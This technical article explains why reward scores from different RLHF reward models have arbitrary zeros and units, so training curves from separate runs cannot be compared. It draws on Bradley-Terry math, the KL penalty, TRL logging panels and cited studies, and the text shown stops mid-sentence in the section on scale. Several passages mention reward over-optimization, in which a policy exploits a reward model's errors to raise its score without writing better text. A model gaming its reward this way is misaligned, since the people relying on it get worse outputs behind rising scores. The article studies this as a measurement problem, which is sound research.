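# Why reward magnitudes from different reward models cannot be compared across RLHF runs

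## How a reward model is trained and what a reward curve records

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, but people can usually say which of two replies they prefer. RLHF uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now one part of post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists two other parts: instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of questions and answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

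During a run, the training software plots the average score of the language model's responses at each step. This average, called the training reward, normally rises. If two runs used different reward models, an engineer has no basis for preferring the one whose curve ends higher. A run that ends at 6 need not be better than one that ends at 2, because each reward model has its own zero and unit.

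### The pipeline

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds an early OpenAI system for summarizing Reddit posts, with published code, models and training logs. The rebuilt system is small by current standards but has all the usual parts.

The starting points were three models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each was first trained on 116,722 posts with human-written summaries to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of the summary. The resulting model, called the supervised model, can already write passable summaries.

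Comparison data is then collected. Various models write summaries of the same post, and a human labeler marks the better of two. Huang and colleagues used 92,858 such pairs. Their reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model plus a small output layer, with random initial weights, that turns the model's internal state into a number. The layer produces a number at every token, but training uses only the one at the end of the text, which is the score.

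In the last stage, another copy of the supervised model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning trains. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In Huang and colleagues' runs, this loop covered a million summaries. A frozen copy of the supervised model, the reference policy, is used throughout to measure how much the policy has changed.

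### From comparisons to scores

A labeler's choice says which response won and nothing about by how much. To get numbers out of such choices, reward model training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how hidden strengths produce visible wins. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the assumption is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

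The function σ, the logistic function, maps any difference to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half.

Huang and colleagues report the scores that a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave to several summaries of one post. The human-written summary scored −1.6587, and the summary from the 1-billion-parameter supervised model scored −3.4151. The difference is 1.7564, and σ(1.7564) is about 0.853, so the reward model predicts that a labeler would choose the human-written summary over the other about 85 times in 100.

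Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices the labelers actually made become as probable as possible. Write y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one. The loss on a single pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

For the pair above, the loss is 0.159 if the labeler chose the human-written summary and 1.916 if the labeler chose the other. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so the minus signs in the example carry no information about quality.

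### The objective of the reinforcement learning stage

A policy that simply maximized the score would be free to drift toward any text the reward model happens to rate highly, including text no person would want. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and the average is over prompts and the policy's sampled responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The KL coefficient β is the number of score points subtracted per nat. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.05, so a divergence of 20 nats subtracts one point.

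If the policy could take any shape at all, this objective would have an exact solution for each prompt:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the definition of π_opt into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

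In words, the ideal policy is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted. Each response keeps the probability it had, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and then everything shrinks or stretches to add up to one again. A response the reference policy could never produce stays impossible, however well it would score. For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

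π_opt(y₁|x) / π_opt(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

With β at 0.05, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by e², about 7.4. An advantage of a full point multiplies them by e²⁰, roughly 485 million. An actual run has limited steps and a network of limited flexibility, so it may stop far short of this ideal. The formula shows which responses the objective favours and how strongly. The score appears in it only as the ratio r/β, so the effect of a given score depends on β.

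The closed form can also be solved for r, which gives β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus β log Z(x), a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains on such comparisons without a separate reward model, therefore uses β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) alone as the score of a response.

### Advantages

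Policy updates depend on a response's advantage, not directly on its score. The advantage is how much better the response did than a baseline, the result expected for that prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that each update takes the direction that makes a sampled response more likely and multiplies it by the advantage. A positive advantage therefore makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the update's average direction, provided the baseline does not depend on the response being evaluated.

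The two most common algorithms in this literature compute their baselines differently. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the remaining reward from the text so far, and a token's advantage reflects how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their mean is 3, their standard deviation is 1.87, and their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Lambert's *Lecture 4* shows in code that the algorithms also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO subtracts it from the reward token by token before computing advantages, while GRPO computes advantages from the scores and adds the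 penalty to the loss. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in the widely used open-source library TRL, gives a default β of zero, which removes the penalty.

### What a panel labelled "reward" holds

These design choices also appear in the logs. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes three of the panels in TRL's PPO trainer: objective/scores is the mean output of the reward model, objective/non_score_reward is β times the KL divergence, and objective/rlhf_reward is the first minus the second. Tunix, another training library, also separates raw "score" panels from "rewards" panels and logs the KL penalty under its own name, according to its *Metrics* documentation. AgentScope's *trinity.trainer.verl.utils module* has separate panels for scores and rewards too.

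The raw score and the penalized reward can differ greatly. In two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats. At a β of 0.05, the penalties are 2.5 and 4.25 points. If one person plotted the score and another plotted the penalized reward for the same policy at the same step, their numbers would differ by that much, and both could call them "the reward".

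Under GRPO, "reward" usually has yet another meaning. The current TRL documentation describes the "reward" panel as the average, over responses, of a weighted sum of the user's reward functions. A run with two reward functions therefore logs a number that depends on the weights the user gave them. For REINFORCE leave-one-out, Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* defines the reward mathematically as the score minus the KL penalty, but describes the "reward" panel as the sum of the reward functions, without mentioning the penalty. A user would have to read the code to find out whether the plotted value includes the penalty.

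Some panels plot a normalized reward. A logging guide from Hugging Face describes GRPO's "reward" as a mean taken after normalization within each group. Taken literally, that curve would stay at zero for the whole run, because subtracting a group's mean from its members makes their average zero. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, written for reinforcement learning in simulators, warns that its logged step reward is divided by episode length and is "hard to read as real performance". It recommends using the success rate instead.

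The definition of a logged metric can also change between versions of the same software. An older edition of the Hugging Face page on GRPO defines reward_std as the average standard deviation within groups of sibling responses, whereas the current edition computes it over the full batch, so it also includes differences between prompts. A raw score may also include a constant that the reward model did not produce. TRL's PPO trainer can subtract a fixed amount from the score of any response that lacks an end-of-text token, and Huang and colleagues assign such responses a fixed score of −1. Early in a run, the mean score may therefore rise partly because the policy has learned to end its responses with that token.

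### Three comparisons

The simplest use of a reward curve is to compare checkpoints, copies of the policy saved at different steps of one run. The reward model is the same, the panel shows the same quantity, and the prompts come from the same pool, so if the mean score goes from 1 to 3, the later policy scores two points higher by that reward model's measure. But the policy may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors, a failure known as over-optimization. The two runs with KL divergences of 50 and 85 ended with higher penalized rewards, yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

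Two runs that share a reward model also share its zero and its unit, so their scores are comparable in principle. However, the runs may have used different prompts, and some prompts get higher scores than others regardless of what the policy writes. They may also have used different KL coefficients (β). At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the penalty is 0.5 points with a β of 0.05 and 2 points with a β of 0.2, so the penalized curves would differ even if the two policies were identical. Comparing such runs requires scoring both policies on the same prompts, using the shared reward model's raw output, and reporting the KL divergence with the result.

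Reward values from runs that used different reward models cannot be validly compared, and Huang and colleagues' measurements indicate how large the error can be. They trained reward models with four random seeds at each of three sizes and evaluated all of them on the same validation set. The mean score was 2.11 for the 1-billion-parameter models, 0.93 for the 2.8-billion ones and 4.78 for the 6.9-billion ones. The summaries were the same each time, so the differences come from the reward models alone. The mean scores also don't track the quality of the reward models. The 2.8-billion models gave lower scores on average than the 1-billion models, even though they agreed with the labelers more often (66.9% of the time against 62.8%). The four 2.8-billion models differed only in their seed, yet their mean scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twice the gap between the averages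 for the two smaller sizes. Two training curves from runs with different reward models could therefore be several points apart before either policy had learned anything.

Temperature scales also differ in where they put zero and in the size of a unit. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is therefore warmer than a room at 50 degrees Fahrenheit, although its number is smaller. A fixed formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but generally no such formula exists for two reward models, because they can also rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

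## The offset: why a reward model's zero is arbitrary

Adding 4 to every score a reward model outputs would not change how well it fits the labelers' choices. The best policy under the model would also stay the same, but a run that had ended at a reward of 2 would now end at 6. The added number can even differ from prompt to prompt if labelers only compare responses to the same prompt.

### Why neither training stage fixes the zero

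Take a reward model r and a constant c, and define a shifted model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c. For any chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r,

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = [r(x, y_c) + c] − [r(x, y_r) + c] = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r),

so −log σ(r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r)) = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

Adding a constant c to every score leaves the loss on every pair unchanged. The same is true if c is replaced with c(x), a number that may differ for each prompt x. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same c(x), and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The function c(x) could be 5 for coding questions and −40 for requests for poems, and no number of same-prompt comparisons would reveal it. A single score therefore has no probabilistic meaning of its own, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

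The reinforcement learning stage does not fix the zero either. In the closed-form solution, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Under the shifted model this weight becomes

π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) + c(x))/β) = exp(c(x)/β) · π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The factor exp(c(x)/β) is the same for every response to the prompt, so it also multiplies the normalizing sum Z(x) and cancels when we divide by Z(x). The ideal policy is unchanged, but the highest attainable value of the objective, β log Z(x), rises by c(x).

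Actual updates behave much the same way. GRPO removes the offset c(x) by subtracting the group's mean, so a group scoring 11, 12, 13 and 16 produces the same advantages as one scoring 1, 2, 3 and 6. In PPO, the value function has to learn the offset from data, and until it does, its errors can disturb the early updates.

The offset doesn't cancel, and can affect what the policy learns, when the training code mixes the reward model's scores with a fixed number, such as the −1 that Huang and colleagues assign to summaries without an end-of-text token. They intend the −1 as a penalty, but in the previous section's example the supervised model's finished summary scored −3.42, so an unfinished one would have scored higher. If the reward model added 4 points to every score, the finished summary would score 0.58 and the −1 would act as a penalty.

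### What sets the zero in practice

A reward model still has to output some number, and details of its training determine the level. Its score is w · h + b, where h is the network's internal state at the end of the text, w is the list of weights in the output layer, and b is a bias term, if the layer has one. The bias enters both scores of a pair equally, so the gradient of the loss with respect to b is exactly zero. With respect to w, the gradient is

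−(1 − σ(Δ)) · (h_c − h_r),

where Δ is the score difference and h_c and h_r are the internal states for the chosen and rejected responses. Any component that the two states share disappears from this expression. Suppose m is the average internal state over all texts. The product w · m contributes the same amount to every score, and the loss contains no term that pulls it toward a particular value.

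The starting value of w · m is random because Huang and colleagues draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the number of entries in h. If the entries of m have a typical size s, then w · m typically has a size of about s and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A wider network does not reduce this size, because a sum of d terms with random signs grows with the square root of d and the weights shrink by the same factor.

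Training then moves this level as a side effect, because the updates that separate chosen from rejected responses also change w and, through the layers below it, m. Changing the order of the training pairs changes the optimizer's path and can leave the scores at a different level. Weight decay pulls parameters toward zero, but it does not make a score of zero meaningful.

The loss also does not set the level of a reward model's outputs at tokens before the end of a text, because it does not apply to them. Huang and colleagues found that these outputs were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined. For one summary, the outputs at the first three tokens were −4.87, −4.47 and −5.85, and the score at the end was 0.65. Evidently, a level that the loss does not set can be quite consistent without carrying any information about quality.

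A reward model scores every prompt with the same parameters, so the offsets of different prompts are not independent. Prompts that produce similar internal states in the model tend to get similar offsets. The offset c(x) therefore varies smoothly, but it can still differ greatly between, say, a request for code and a request for a poem.

### Four seeds of one recipe

The mean scores quoted earlier from Huang and colleagues are the clearest measurement of these offsets. The table adds the range and spread of the scores, where spread is the standard deviation of the scores within one reward model. Each figure is an average over four seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds after the ± sign.

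| Parameters | Mean score | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread | Agreement with labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.11 ± 0.94 | −5.46 ± 1.75 | 8.27 ± 0.99 | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 62.8% ± 0.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.93 ± 2.39 | −5.04 ± 2.55 | 5.96 ± 2.45 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | 66.9% ± 0.3 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.78 ± 1.55 | −3.02 ± 1.42 | 11.75 ± 2.20 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | 68.9% ± 0.4 |

Agreement with the labelers hardly changes from seed to seed, and the spread of scores changes only a little. Both depend on score differences, which the loss constrains. The mean score varies far more. Among the four 2.8-billion-parameter models, its standard deviation across seeds is 2.39, which is larger than the spread of scores within a typical model. Four numbers within a 4-point range cannot have a standard deviation that large, so at least two of the models must have had means more than 4 points apart. The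 models' lowest, mean and highest scores also vary by nearly equal amounts, as expected if changing the seed mainly moves all the scores up or down together.

The scores come from the validation comparisons, which cover a wider range of summaries than the training data, with 241 distinct pairings of summary-writing models instead of 47. After training, Huang and colleagues centered each reward model by subtracting its mean score on human-written summaries, so that those summaries average zero. They do not state whether they made the table's measurements before or after this step.

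The table probably shows scores from before centering, with the offsets that training produces when nobody corrects them. If the 6.9-billion-parameter models had already been centered, a mean of 4.78 would put the model-written validation summaries almost five points above the human-written ones. That would be hard to reconcile with two examples that Huang and colleagues print with scores from a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In those examples, the human-written summaries scored −1.66 and 1.34, while those of the 1-billion-parameter supervised model scored −3.42 and −3.99.

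### How the mix of prompts moves the curve

When offsets differ between prompts, changing the mix of prompts can change the average training reward even if the reward model and the policy stay fixed. Suppose a policy's answers to coding questions score about 5 and its answers to requests for advice score about −1. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the average is 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · (−1) = 2.0. With 80% coding questions, it rises to 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · (−1) = 3.8, an increase of 1.8 points with no change in the quality of the answers.

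A change in the prompt mix can also hide an improvement. If the policy gains a full point on every prompt while the share of coding questions drops from 80% to 50%, the logged mean falls from 3.8 to 3.0. Random sampling also moves the mean, because the number of coding questions varies from batch to batch. For prompts drawn from the equal mix, this variation gives the mean a standard deviation of about 0.38 points in batches of 64 and about 0.13 in batches of 512, the size Huang and colleagues used for PPO.

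A second reward model could predict the same preferences within every prompt but with the levels swapped, so that coding answers score −1 and advice scores 5. On the mix with 80% coding questions, the same policy would average 0.2 instead of 3.8. An engineer who saw only the first model's scores might conclude that the policy was better at coding than at giving advice, while the second model's scores would suggest the opposite. Coding answers may really be better, but same-prompt comparisons cannot distinguish this from a difference in offset.

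### Whether one network learns a common zero

A natural objection is that a reward model is a single network, not a separate table of scores for each prompt. If it learns what makes an answer accurate or clear, it should apply the same standard to every prompt, so an excellent answer to one question should outscore a poor answer to another. The free function c(x) would then exist in theory but hardly matter in a trained model.

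The comparison data alone gives no common zero. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with public arenas, where people compare the answers of competing language models. One such arena ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. Chains of comparisons link the models, so the data can fix all their scores up to one shared constant. In a typical reward modeling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons and no chain extends beyond a single pair. Any link between prompts has to come from the reward model's network.

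A linear model, where a score is a weighted sum of features, shows most easily how far the network can supply that link. Training then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, as Sun and colleagues recount. A feature such as "the response contains a factual error" can differ within a pair, so its weight is learned, and the same weight applies on every prompt. A feature such as "the prompt asks for code" is identical for both responses, so its difference is always zero and the data gives no information about its weight. The objection is therefore partly right. A network can learn a common standard for the features that vary between responses, but same-prompt data doesn't determine how much the prompt itself contributes to the score.

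Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions and with enough comparisons, a neural reward model's score differences converge to the true ones, so the scores are correct up to an additive constant. However, their setup allows the two responses in a pair to answer different prompts, and the theorem bounds the average error over pairs like those in the data. If both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, adding a prompt-dependent offset c(x) to the reward r does not change this error, so the theorem cannot rule out such offsets.

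Comparing responses to different prompts would constrain the prompts' offsets. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons with six language models and two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They generated two responses per prompt and labeled 40,000 pairs, either keeping each pair within one prompt or randomly matching responses to different prompts. They then used each reward model to pick the best of many sampled responses. The responses picked using reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs scored higher on a separate "gold" reward model.

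Their explanation is that cross-prompt pairs are easier to label correctly. If true scores within each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two responses to the same prompt differ by 1.13 points on average, while responses to two prompts with means 2 points apart differ by 2.10. Labelers make fewer errors when the gap is larger. In Sun and colleagues' model of labelers, doubling the standard deviation raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. Consistent with this explanation, cross-prompt pairs helped most in experiments where the two responses to each prompt were the middle-ranked ones out of ten, and much less where they were the best and the worst.

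This result is good evidence for a way of collecting data but weak evidence of a common zero across prompts. The evaluation picks the best response to each prompt, which depends only on how that prompt's responses are ranked, so it would give the same result whatever the offsets were. The labels also came from the gold reward model. If that model's zero differed between prompts, the new model would learn those differences from the cross-prompt labels as differences in quality. Even ideal cross-prompt data leaves one constant undetermined for the whole reward model, which is enough to separate the reward curves of two runs.

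A direct test has to rank responses to different prompts against each other. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled 948 responses from real conversations, each labeled as well or badly received by the user. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen well-received response outscores a randomly chosen badly received one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

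Offsets that differ between prompts can severely lower ROC-AUC without affecting accuracy within prompts. For example, a reward model might always score a good response one point above a bad one to the same prompt, but give scores near 5 on half the prompts and near −1 on the other half. A bad response to a high-scoring prompt then outscores a good response to a low-scoring one. Such pairs are a quarter of all good-bad pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75 even though the model never misranks two responses to the same prompt.

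Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 responses labeled with one of four levels of user satisfaction, and compared it with several reward models trained on preference pairs. WildReward's score is the expected level, from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. Training does fix the zero of this score, because adding a constant would change the predicted levels and hence the loss. WildReward had a clearly higher ROC-AUC than the Bradley-Terry models, but its advantage did not extend to every benchmark. On RewardBench, which tests choices between two responses, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0%, and seven of the eight conventional models in the comparison scored higher, up to 95.1%. It beat all eight on the hard part of RM-Bench, another such benchmark.

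The result suggests that a reward model can be good at choosing between two responses without giving comparable scores across prompts. It does not show how much of the gap comes from offsets. The 948 test responses came from the same collection of conversations as WildReward's training data and were labeled in nearly the same way, so WildReward had an advantage apart from its training objective. Training a Bradley-Terry model on pairs from those conversations would give a fairer comparison.

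## The scale: what sets the spread of the scores, and how it interacts with the KL penalty

Unlike the zero, the unit of a reward model's scores has a meaning under the Bradley-Terry model. A response that scores one point above another should win 73% of comparisons, because σ(1) = 0.73, whichever reward model produced the scores. In practice, the size of a point depends on the labels, the length of training, the network and the loss function. Two reward models fitted to the same people's judgements can therefore differ in scale as well as offset, and a gain of two points can mean different things in the two runs. When the run has a KL penalty, a difference in scale also changes the policy.

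### The logistic unit

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the score difference gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that a labeler prefers y₁. Each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.72, so gaps of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to preferences of 73%, 88% and 95%.

The loss fixes this unit. For a pair on which 73% of labelers prefer the first response, the average loss is 0.582 at a gap of 1 and 0.665 at a gap of 2. Doubling every score therefore makes the fit worse, but adding a constant to every score does not. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) restates the classical guarantee that, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting enough comparisons of a fixed mix of pairs recovers the true gaps.

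The unit of reward is partly a convention. Zhu and colleagues note that one can divide all the rewards by a temperature. If a training script uses σ(Δ/2) instead of σ(Δ), where Δ is the score gap, a 73% preference corresponds to a gap of two points instead of one.

### How labeler agreement sets the gap

Suppose two groups of labelers compare the same two summaries, A and B. In the first group, which is hurried and has brief instructions, 80% prefer A. In the second, which has more training, 95% do. A reward model that fits the first group perfectly scores A higher than B by ln 4 = 1.39 points, and one that fits the second group perfectly scores it higher by ln 19 = 2.94 points. The second gap is more than twice the first, even though the summaries are the same and both models are correct about their labelers.

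A score gap thus depends on both how much the responses differ and how reliably the labelers notice the difference. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models the labelers' reliability as a separate scale function and finds that the data cannot distinguish it from the difference in reward without a further assumption. Reliability can also vary by topic. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale for each prompt, which is hard because many datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt. It estimates the scales with auxiliary models trained on other prompts, and restricts them to between 1/2 and 2 with a geometric mean of 1.

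Labeling errors shrink large gaps by a greater factor than small ones. If a labeler records the wrong choice 10% of the time, a pair with 99% true agreement shows 89.2% agreement, and its gap falls from 4.60 to 2.11. A pair with 60% true agreement shows 58%, and its gap falls only from 0.41 to 0.32. No single conversion factor would therefore turn the noisy model's scores into those of a model trained on clean labels.

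Labels that are too consistent have the opposite effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so a pair that the gold model rated at 55% to 45% received the same label as a pair it rated at 99% to 1%. Gao and colleagues recognized that this distorts the scale, and after their experiments they corrected for it by rescaling each trained model's scores to fit labels that kept the gold model's probabilities. An AI judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair creates the same problem in ordinary preference data.

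Most datasets contain a single vote per pair, which makes every pair look unanimous. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that measuring the preference rate of a fairly close pair to within 10 percentage points takes between 28 and 97 votes, depending on the required confidence. A reward model can still learn an 80% preference by pooling similar pairs. If it cannot tell five pairs apart, and the labels favour the more polite response in four of them, the loss is lowest when the model scores the more polite response ln 4 higher than the other in all five.

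Lin and colleagues also tested whether a trained reward model's score gaps grow with agreement. They took 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. All 12 verdicts agreed on fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest score gaps, compared with more than 50% in the fifth with the largest. Larger gaps go with greater agreement, but only loosely, and repeated verdicts from one model are only a rough substitute for the votes of different people.

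### How training spreads the scores

The network stops pooling pairs once it can distinguish them. A large network may find a feature that separates every chosen response in the training data from its rejected partner. The loss then has no minimum at any finite scale, because multiplying all the scores by a number above 1 always lowers it. For a correctly ranked pair, the loss is 0.313 at a score gap of 1, 0.049 at 3 and 0.007 at 5.

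*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that for linear models in this situation, the direction of the weight vector converges under gradient descent while its length grows without limit. For a linear reward model, the ranking of responses would therefore stabilize while the scores kept spreading. The spreading slows because the gradient on a gap Δ is 1 − σ(Δ), which falls from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. If training moved the gap directly with a fixed step size, each further point would take about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. The final scale depends on when training stops.

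A single pair of responses that is rarely compared can make the fitted score gap infinite. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The first and second are compared 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. The true gap between the first and third is 1, but the best-fitting gap is plus infinity if the first wins that comparison (probability 0.73) and minus infinity if it loses (probability 0.27).

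The spreading shows up as a rising loss on held-out data. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of new pairs correctly. If all its gaps have size 1, its average loss on those pairs is 0.61. If all of them grow to 3, the loss rises to 0.95 with no change in the ranking, because each mistake adds more to the loss. This may partly explain why a reward model's test loss can get worse after one pass through the training data, an observation that Zhu and colleagues recount from earlier work. Engineers who stop training at the lowest test loss therefore also set the scale of the scores.

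Regularization can make the optimal score gap finite. Label smoothing, for example, treats each recorded choice as slightly uncertain. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that with smoothing of strength α, the gradient vanishes when σ(Δ) = 1 − α. The paper's setting of α = 0.1 gives a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for a pair that the model can fit perfectly, while α = 0.01 would give ln 99 ≈ 4.60. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gets a finite gap from a KL penalty on the reward model itself. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues that the implicit score margins in direct preference optimization can also grow without limit and make a language model more confident in its factual errors.

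The random seed affects the scale of the scores less than it affects their offset. Huang and colleagues found that the spread of scores differed more between model sizes than between seeds. Two reward models trained with the same recipe may therefore have similar scales, while changing the recipe can change the scale considerably.

### Hidden states and loss functions

The network also constrains the gap, which depends on the output weights w and on the final internal states, or hidden states, h_c and h_r of the chosen and rejected responses:

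Δ = ‖w‖ · ‖h_c − h_r‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and ψ is the angle between w and the difference of the hidden states. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured which of these factors grows during training. They trained reward models from six Llama and Qwen base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, served as the gold standard.

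Averaged over four seeds, the length of w was near 1 both before and after training. Hong and colleagues tracked the hidden states of two 3-billion-parameter models. In both, the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew throughout training and became more uneven, with a long tail of pairs that were very far apart. Score gaps can therefore widen because the hidden states move apart, even if the output layer hardly changes.

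Hong and colleagues argue that this uneven growth makes reward models less reliable on unfamiliar text, and their comparison of loss functions partly supports this. A loss that pushes scores apart harder than the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss gave consistently lower accuracy, and a loss that stops rewarding gaps beyond a fixed size sometimes did better. But a loss that divides each gap by the size of the two scores did worse in every test, so the length of the hidden state seems to carry some useful information.

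Hong and colleagues' remedy adds the squared mean score of each training batch to the loss. They present this as a penalty on extreme scores, but the added term is zero whenever a batch averages zero, however widely its scores spread. It therefore acts directly on the offset and only indirectly on the scale. They still measured more uniform hidden-state lengths with the penalty. Effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the hidden states occupy, rose from 23.34 on training data to 33.76 on a new benchmark with the ordinary loss, but only from 33.45 to 33.59 with the penalty. On RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, so overall accuracy barely changed.

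The distance between hidden states also affects how much a reward model learns from each pair. Xie and colleagues show that the size of an update is roughly the prediction error, 1 − σ(Δ), multiplied by that distance. They also found that among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, updates grew with distance. A correct program and a copy with one wrong variable have nearly identical hidden states, so they produce a weak update even if the model ranks them wrongly. A refusal and a harmful answer are far apart, so they produce a strong update. In the RewardBench benchmark, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances.

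To counter this, they weight each pair by a running average of the distance in recent batches, divided by the pair's own distance. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category rose from 75.41% to 80.71% for Gemma and from 71.70% to 76.93% for Llama. In a smaller repetition with five seeds, the average gain was 5.16 points. The running average was essential because typical distances drift during training, and without it Gemma's reasoning accuracy fell to 65.04%.

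These accuracies measure rankings, not the size of the gaps between scores. Still, if ‖w‖ stays near 1, the gap between two responses can't be much larger than the distance between their hidden states, so two nearly identical programs can get only a small gap even when every programmer would choose the same one. Even within a single reward model, a one-point gap may therefore reflect a stronger preference in coding than in conversation.

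Some loss functions do not keep scores in the logistic unit. One variant that Xie and colleagues tested subtracts a margin from the gap before applying σ. With a constant margin of 1 and 80% agreement, the best gap is about 2.15 instead of 1.39. Hong and colleagues' comparison includes a loss that divides each gap by the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves that loss unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary, like the zero.

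### Rewards with their own ranges

Rewards that do not come from comparisons have their own units. A regression model trained on ratings from 1 to 5 predicts numbers on that scale. A rubric score is the sum of points for separate criteria, so its range depends on the number of criteria and their weights. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. If each step can earn at most one point, the sum for a ten-step solution can reach 10, while the average can be at most 1.

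A verifier, a program that checks answers, usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, as in *expo* (2026), a method for training on mathematical reasoning. The mean reward is then the share of correct answers. *C-GRPO* (2026) also uses rewards of 0 and 1, but gives −1 to outputs with fewer than five tokens or fewer than eight different characters, so its mean reward is no longer the share of correct answers. If 60% of the answers are correct and 10% receive −1, the mean is 0.5.

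A one-point difference in reward separates a failed answer from a correct one under a verifier, while under an ideal Bradley-Terry model it means the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time. An engineer who adds the two rewards together must choose how many preference-model points a correct answer is worth.

### Why scale and the KL coefficient trade off

Multiplying every score by a positive number a changes the reinforcement learning objective to

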